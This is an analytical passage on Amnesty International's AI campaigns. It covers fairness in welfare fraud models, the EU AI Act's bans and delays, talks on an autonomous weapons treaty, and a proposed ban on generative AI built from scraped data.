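Many governments and researchers think they can fix a biased model by measuring the bias and correcting it. One common method is to require the model to flag equal shares of each group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women claim a benefit, 100 of the men and 50 of the women have broken the rules, and the model flags 100 of each. If it catches 50 of the guilty men and 25 of the guilty women, it has also flagged 5.6% of the innocent men and 7.9% of the innocent women. Flagging fewer women could even out the false alarm rates, but then the shares flagged would no longer be equal. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, and they can't determine that from statistics.

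The best-known real example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were correct at similar rates for white and Black defendants, 59% and 63%. But among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label.

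Amnesty International objects that such corrections only spread the harm more evenly. They can also miss people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a model trained on honest mistakes will still detect mistakes rather than fraud. Amnesty's main example is Amsterdam, which spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros trying to build a fair welfare fraud model. The city hired consultants, audited the model for bias and asked welfare recipients for advice. In a live pilot the model was still biased and found no more than human caseworkers did, so the city dropped it. This is good evidence that fairness is difficult even for people who try hard. It also supports testing, since the city discovered the model's failures before relying on it.

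Amnesty also rejects a more careful method, testing risk factors on random samples. If officials check claimants at random, the results don't depend on whom they suspected before, and researchers can see whether a risk factor is associated with misuse. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used this method to test a profile that the education agency DUO applied to students who received a grant for living away from home. It found no statistical support for two of the three criteria, age and type of education. The third, distance from the parents' home, did predict misuse, but it correlated so strongly with migration background that Algorithm Audit judged it inappropriate too.

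Amnesty replies that random samples remove only one kind of bias, because the data still reflect an unequal society. It adds that checking criteria one at a time can miss a combination that singles out a minority. Both points are fair, but in the DUO case every criterion in the profile failed under the method Amnesty criticises, so the method is hardly just a way to approve bad systems.

Amnesty's position has also shifted. In 2024 it criticised the Danish authorities for withholding the statistics and technical audits that could have shown how their models treated different groups. In its glossary that year, Amnesty called fairness methods "an important element" of making AI unbiased, while in the 2026 glossary it calls them "a routine element". Both glossaries also describe the methods as limited.

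The two positions are compatible because Amnesty International holds that statistics can raise a suspicion of discrimination but cannot prove its absence. It can therefore ask for the data without accepting a good result as proof that the system does not discriminate. But this gives an agency like UDK little reason to cooperate, because the data could be used to condemn its models but not to clear them.

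With Amnesty's support, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated a fraud detection model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had used since at least 2013. They found that it disproportionately flagged women, low earners, people without degrees, and people who were born abroad or had parents born abroad. After these findings, the data protection authority opened an investigation, and the agency suspended the system in November 2025, according to Computer Weekly.

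In France, the family benefits agency CNAF has scored claimants since 2010. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the scoring code and found that being unemployed, having a low income, or working while disabled raised a person's score. In October 2024, Amnesty and 14 other organisations asked the country's highest administrative court to stop the system. CNAF published its current code in January 2026. The organisations have obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, according to Amnesty, acknowledges discriminatory effects.

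### Scores, hunches and random checks

The Dutch scandal gives some support to the argument that officials can be more prejudiced than a program. The model gave foreign parents extra points, but officials decided to investigate every Ghanaian. This is evidence against relying on officials' hunches, but not against the random checks that Amnesty prefers.

Checks based on DUO's profile found misuse of the student grant in 28% to 39% of cases, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% for random checks. Amnesty International calls the profile a severe failure because more than six in ten of the students it selected had done nothing wrong, but the same was true of more than 96% of students checked at random. To find 100 cases of misuse, DUO would need roughly 260 to 360 checks using the profile or 2,600 to 2,800 random checks.

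A profile does better than random selection only if its criteria have some connection with the misuse, or if officials look harder at the people it selects. Choosing students by the first letter of their surname, for example, would do no better than chance. Amnesty is therefore mistaken when it tries to explain away the gap by claiming that almost any targeted selection will beat a random one when fraud is rare.

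The stronger reply is that random and profile-based checks impose different burdens. A random check implies no suspicion, and its inconvenience does not fall mainly on students with a migration background. The education ministry eventually concluded that the DUO profile was discriminatory, though it still maintained that the profile worked better than random selection. Other profiles have little accuracy to weigh against discrimination. Rotterdam used 315 pieces of information to rank its welfare claimants between 2017 and 2021, and its own evaluation found the model only marginally better than chance.

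The amount of fraud also matters. Lighthouse Reports found that some national auditors estimate welfare fraud at 0.2% to 0.4% of spending, while consulting firms, which often sell the algorithms, estimate nearly 5%. If the auditors are right, a government could make fewer checks and lose relatively little to undetected fraud.

Some official bodies in the Netherlands have moved towards Amnesty's position. In 2025 the national police's scientific advisers recommended that the force stop trying to predict individual behaviour, but its leadership refused, saying it could not ignore developments in AI. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism went further and called on all public authorities to replace data-driven profiling with fair alternatives such as random selection. It found little convincing evidence that profiling is more effective.

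## Which technologies has Amnesty asked lawmakers to ban, and with what result?

Amnesty's investigations can stop one agency's system at a time, but it needs lawmakers to stop a whole class of systems. It has asked the EU to use its AI Act to ban surveillance and profiling tools. It has also asked lawmakers to ban weapons that choose their own targets, and chatbots and image generators built from scraped data. The EU partly met some of the demands on the AI Act, but the other two campaigns have not yet won a ban.

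### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 prohibits a short list of uses, such as social scoring. The Act permits "high-risk" uses, including many in policing, migration and welfare, if developers and users meet duties such as testing and human oversight. It leaves most other uses unregulated, apart from some transparency rules.

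Amnesty lobbied for a longer list of prohibitions as part of a coalition led by European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. In June 2023, Amnesty's *EU: AI Act at risk* called on the European Parliament to ban facial recognition in public places, the profiling of migrants and the forecasting of border movements. It also asked the EU to stop companies from exporting technology they could not sell at home, citing TKH Security, a Dutch company whose cameras Amnesty had found in occupied East Jerusalem. Before the final negotiations that autumn, Amnesty's *EU: AI Act must ban dangerous, AI-powered technologies* added predictive policing and welfare profiling to the list, citing the Dutch childcare scandal as a warning.

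| Amnesty's demand | The final Act |
| --- | --- |
| Ban live facial recognition in public places, whoever uses it | Bans it for police only, with exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing attacks, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Ban retrospective facial recognition, which searches recorded images | Permits it as high-risk, with limits on police use |
| Ban predictive policing | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
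| Ban profiling and risk assessment of migrants | Permits most of it as high-risk |
| Ban forecasting of border movements that is used to deny people asylum | Neither bans it nor lists it as high-risk |
| Ban exports of prohibited tools | Contains no export ban |

EU governments had pushed for the exceptions on live facial recognition, arguing that police should be able to use it to find a kidnapped child or stop a terrorist attack, and that strict conditions would keep its use proportionate. Under the final text, police may use a live scan only to look for specific people, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority has approved it. In an emergency they can start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries whose own law allows them, so campaigners could still win a complete ban on police use in individual countries.

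These conditions are roughly what supporters of regulation want, but police still have to scan everyone to find one person. A city also has to install the cameras and software before the emergency, and it may then want to use them for other purposes.

The rule on retrospective searches is weaker. Police must request approval within 48 hours, unless they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts linked to a crime, which is probably the most common reason to run a search. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, which would probably have ruled out a search like the NYPD's for the two men in Times Square who were not dancing.

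The ban on predictive policing applies to predictions based "solely" on profiling a person. A police force can't lawfully label someone a future burglar purely because of their age, address and debts, but it has a better case if it combines that profile with evidence about a particular crime. The ban generally doesn't cover software that predicts where crimes will happen.

When negotiators agreed on the main points in December 2023, Amnesty said that the failure to ban facial recognition outright set a "devastating global precedent". It had asked for a ban without exceptions, so even the strictest conditions on the technology's use would have fallen short of its demand.

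The EU has since postponed many of the safeguards it adopted in place of bans. In 2026 it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in policing, migration and welfare, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other duties will follow in August 2028. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a post for a research project, reports that the package also restricts intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material.

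The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). The delay matters more to the people these systems assess, who must wait 16 months longer for the protections. Amnesty opposed the package when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, arguing that it would weaken accountability for abuses of digital rights.

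### Are Denmark's fraud scores social scoring?

The delay doesn't affect the prohibitions in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025. Amnesty believes one of them, the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c), may already cover UDK's fraud models. The agency replies that its models have a defined purpose and are proportionate. Both claims can be tested against the article's wording and the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines.

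The first condition in Article 5(1)(c) is that an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. UDK's use of data on households and foreign ties probably meets this condition, provided its models count as AI. A simple rule written entirely by people would not count as AI.

The score must then lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. The guidelines say that treatment can be unfavourable without causing any particular harm, and they give extra inspections for suspected fraud as an example. A UDK investigation could therefore count even if it takes nothing away from an honest claimant.

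Finally, the treatment must be unfair in at least one of two ways: it happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. UDK's reply addresses the second and also draws on the Act's preamble, which protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. But either is enough, so proportionate treatment can still break the rule if it happens in an unrelated context.

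The guidelines discuss almost exactly this use of unrelated data. A welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or a person's behaviour on social media. It may use data that it collected lawfully and that are relevant to the benefit.

The answer therefore probably depends on the model. Whether a claimant lives with a partner is relevant to an allowance for single parents, so there is a good case for a model that detects hidden couples if it uses only that kind of data. "Model Abroad", which scores ties to foreign countries, is harder to defend. A record that someone has moved to Spain is relevant to a benefit that only residents can claim, but being born there or marrying a Spaniard is weak evidence that they have left the country.

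Amnesty's claim is too broad if it means that every fraud score is social scoring, but UDK's general reply doesn't rule out social scoring in all of its models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Even a ruling in Amnesty's favour might only force UDK to remove some data, whereas Amnesty wants governments to stop scoring claimants.

### Autonomous weapons

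The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Amnesty has had to seek a ban on autonomous weapons elsewhere. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Amnesty was a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty against these weapons.

Its demand has become narrower over time. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) called for a ban on all of them before any state deployed them, including weapons meant to injure rather than kill. By contrast, Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, asked for a treaty that would:

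- ban systems that by their nature nobody can use with meaningful human control;
- ban systems designed to target people;
- regulate all other autonomous weapons;
- oblige states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

A missile defence system could remain legal under such a treaty. In *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction*, written for Amnesty's American section, Sabeh (2025) accepts that existing systems can be under human control. The treaty would still have to define "meaningful human control", a term that had no agreed meaning when Amnesty adopted it.

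Amnesty's argument starts from the right to life, which prohibits arbitrary killing even in an emergency. Outside war, police may intentionally kill only as a last resort to protect life, and they must keep checking whether force is still necessary. If a man is waving a knife at a bus stop, an officer can talk to him, notice that he is confused rather than aggressive, and lower her gun when he drops the knife. Amnesty argues that a machine with fixed instructions couldn't make these judgements, and that one flexible enough to try would be too unpredictable to control.

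The second half of that argument is weaker than it seems, because police officers are unpredictable too and the law still lets them carry guns. Amnesty's reply has to be that a court can punish an officer but not a machine, and that commanders can't properly answer for a weapon whose behaviour they don't understand. This is a real problem, though a law could reduce it by making whoever deploys the weapon responsible for what it does.

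Amnesty also argues that letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object and violates their dignity. Like its case against even perfectly accurate facial recognition, this objection would apply however much the technology improved. It is also the hardest objection to weigh against lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not panic or want revenge. If he is right, a ban would protect the dignity of those attacked but lead to more civilian deaths. The dignity argument seems stronger in policing, where officers usually have an alternative to killing, than in war, where soldiers may lawfully shoot enemy fighters without judging each one.

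States that oppose a treaty say existing law is enough. The laws of war already require every attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The United States has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon that can't meet these requirements is already breaking the law, and a new treaty might only deprive law-abiding armies of a useful weapon.

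That position would be more convincing if its supporters were willing to spell out what existing law requires. Lena Rohrbach, who works for Amnesty's German section, describes the last round of talks on a draft text in *Maschine am Abzug* (2026). By her account, negotiators deleted a requirement that a human check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or removed passages on applying current law, such as when a state must review a weapon again after a software update. She mainly blames the American and Russian delegations. Rohrbach is a campaigner, but if her account is accurate, the dispute is also about how to apply existing law, not only whether to add new rules.

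The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified it make decisions by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The final decision instead calls for countries to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without specifying whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

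Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. The opponents were in a minority, with 98 states backing a binding instrument midway through the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

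Those states could get round a Russian veto on starting negotiations in two ways. A majority of the convention's parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference open to all countries, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August. They could also write a treaty outside the convention, a possibility that the chair of the Geneva talks raised in March, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Neither route could make Russia or the United States join. A treaty without the main military powers could still stigmatise the weapons, but its own members might later leave, as several European states recently left the landmine ban treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

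Even a ban agreed in Geneva would not cover the police, because the convention applies only to armed conflict and its first article excludes riots and similar disturbances. Amnesty has raised this gap since 2015. In Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*, Amnesty adviser Rasha Abdul Rahim notes that drones able to fire electric-shock darts and tear gas already exist, and that Israel had used semi-autonomous drones to drop tear gas on protesters in Gaza. Sabeh therefore urged states to discuss policing at UN consultations held outside the convention, in New York in May 2025. Amnesty's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out nearly all police use of autonomous weapons, because police rarely use weapons on anything but people.

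### "Unlawful by Design"

In May 2026, Amnesty International asked states to ban standalone generative AI products built through unlawful web scraping, in a 44-page briefing titled *Unlawful by Design*. Standalone products are those sold specifically to generate text, images, audio or video, such as chatbots. A large part of the public already used the technology.

Developers copy billions of posts and images from the web, often without the explicit consent of the people who made them or appear in them. Amnesty regards this as a mass invasion of privacy that no later safeguard can undo, because it happens before anyone uses the product. The models then absorb the prejudices in the data. *Global: Enormous data pipelines*, Amnesty's press release for the briefing, says that they produce more hateful content as the datasets grow. Amnesty also sees a threat to freedom of thought, because a chatbot's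 suggestions can shape what its users believe.

The briefing also counts environmental damage as a harm. Google's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, according to the company's 2024 report, and communities in Chile, Mexico and Arizona have resisted data centres in areas short of water or electricity. These are reasons to regulate data centres, but they don't affect whether scraping is lawful, since a model trained entirely on licensed books would also need electricity and water.

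Amnesty examined OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. It wrote to all six developers about scraping, but only OpenAI and Meta replied. Microsoft, Amazon and Intel responded to separate questions about environmental harm or discrimination. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is not on Amnesty's list of the ten companies it contacted.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and OpenAI had replaced it several times before the briefing appeared. Its age weakens the evidence on bias, because developers now train models extensively after the initial stage to change how they respond. Its age matters less for the evidence on privacy, because OpenAI disclosed that about 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers have since published less about their data, so an old model may be one of the few whose sources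 outsiders can check. Amnesty still needs evidence about how the developers of current products collected data to show that those products have the same fault.

The legal claim is also stronger in the title than in parts of the text. A passage quoted in the Freelance's *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights* says only that "some generative AI tools risk violating privacy laws". The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a developer may use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", needs the data for it, and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of its own platforms. That case did not involve scraping other companies' sites, but it shows that training without consent is not automatically illegal. Amnesty can reply that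 human rights law may demand more than data protection law, but it would then have to show that no form of scraping could pass a proportionality test.

The proposed ban also has an odd scope. Amnesty International defines unlawful web scraping as "the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web", without reference to personal data or consent. Read literally, this would cover a model trained only on old novels downloaded in bulk. But the ban would exempt generative AI offered as an optional feature of a larger product. A company could apparently keep a model in its word processor after withdrawing a chatbot that ran on it, even though the invasion of privacy would be the same.

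Amnesty has separately demanded that companies stop scraping personal data without consent, which addresses the harm it describes more directly. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already contains a narrow ban of this kind. It prohibits building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage, the method behind Clearview AI's search engine. The Act requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training content but does not ban them from scraping it.
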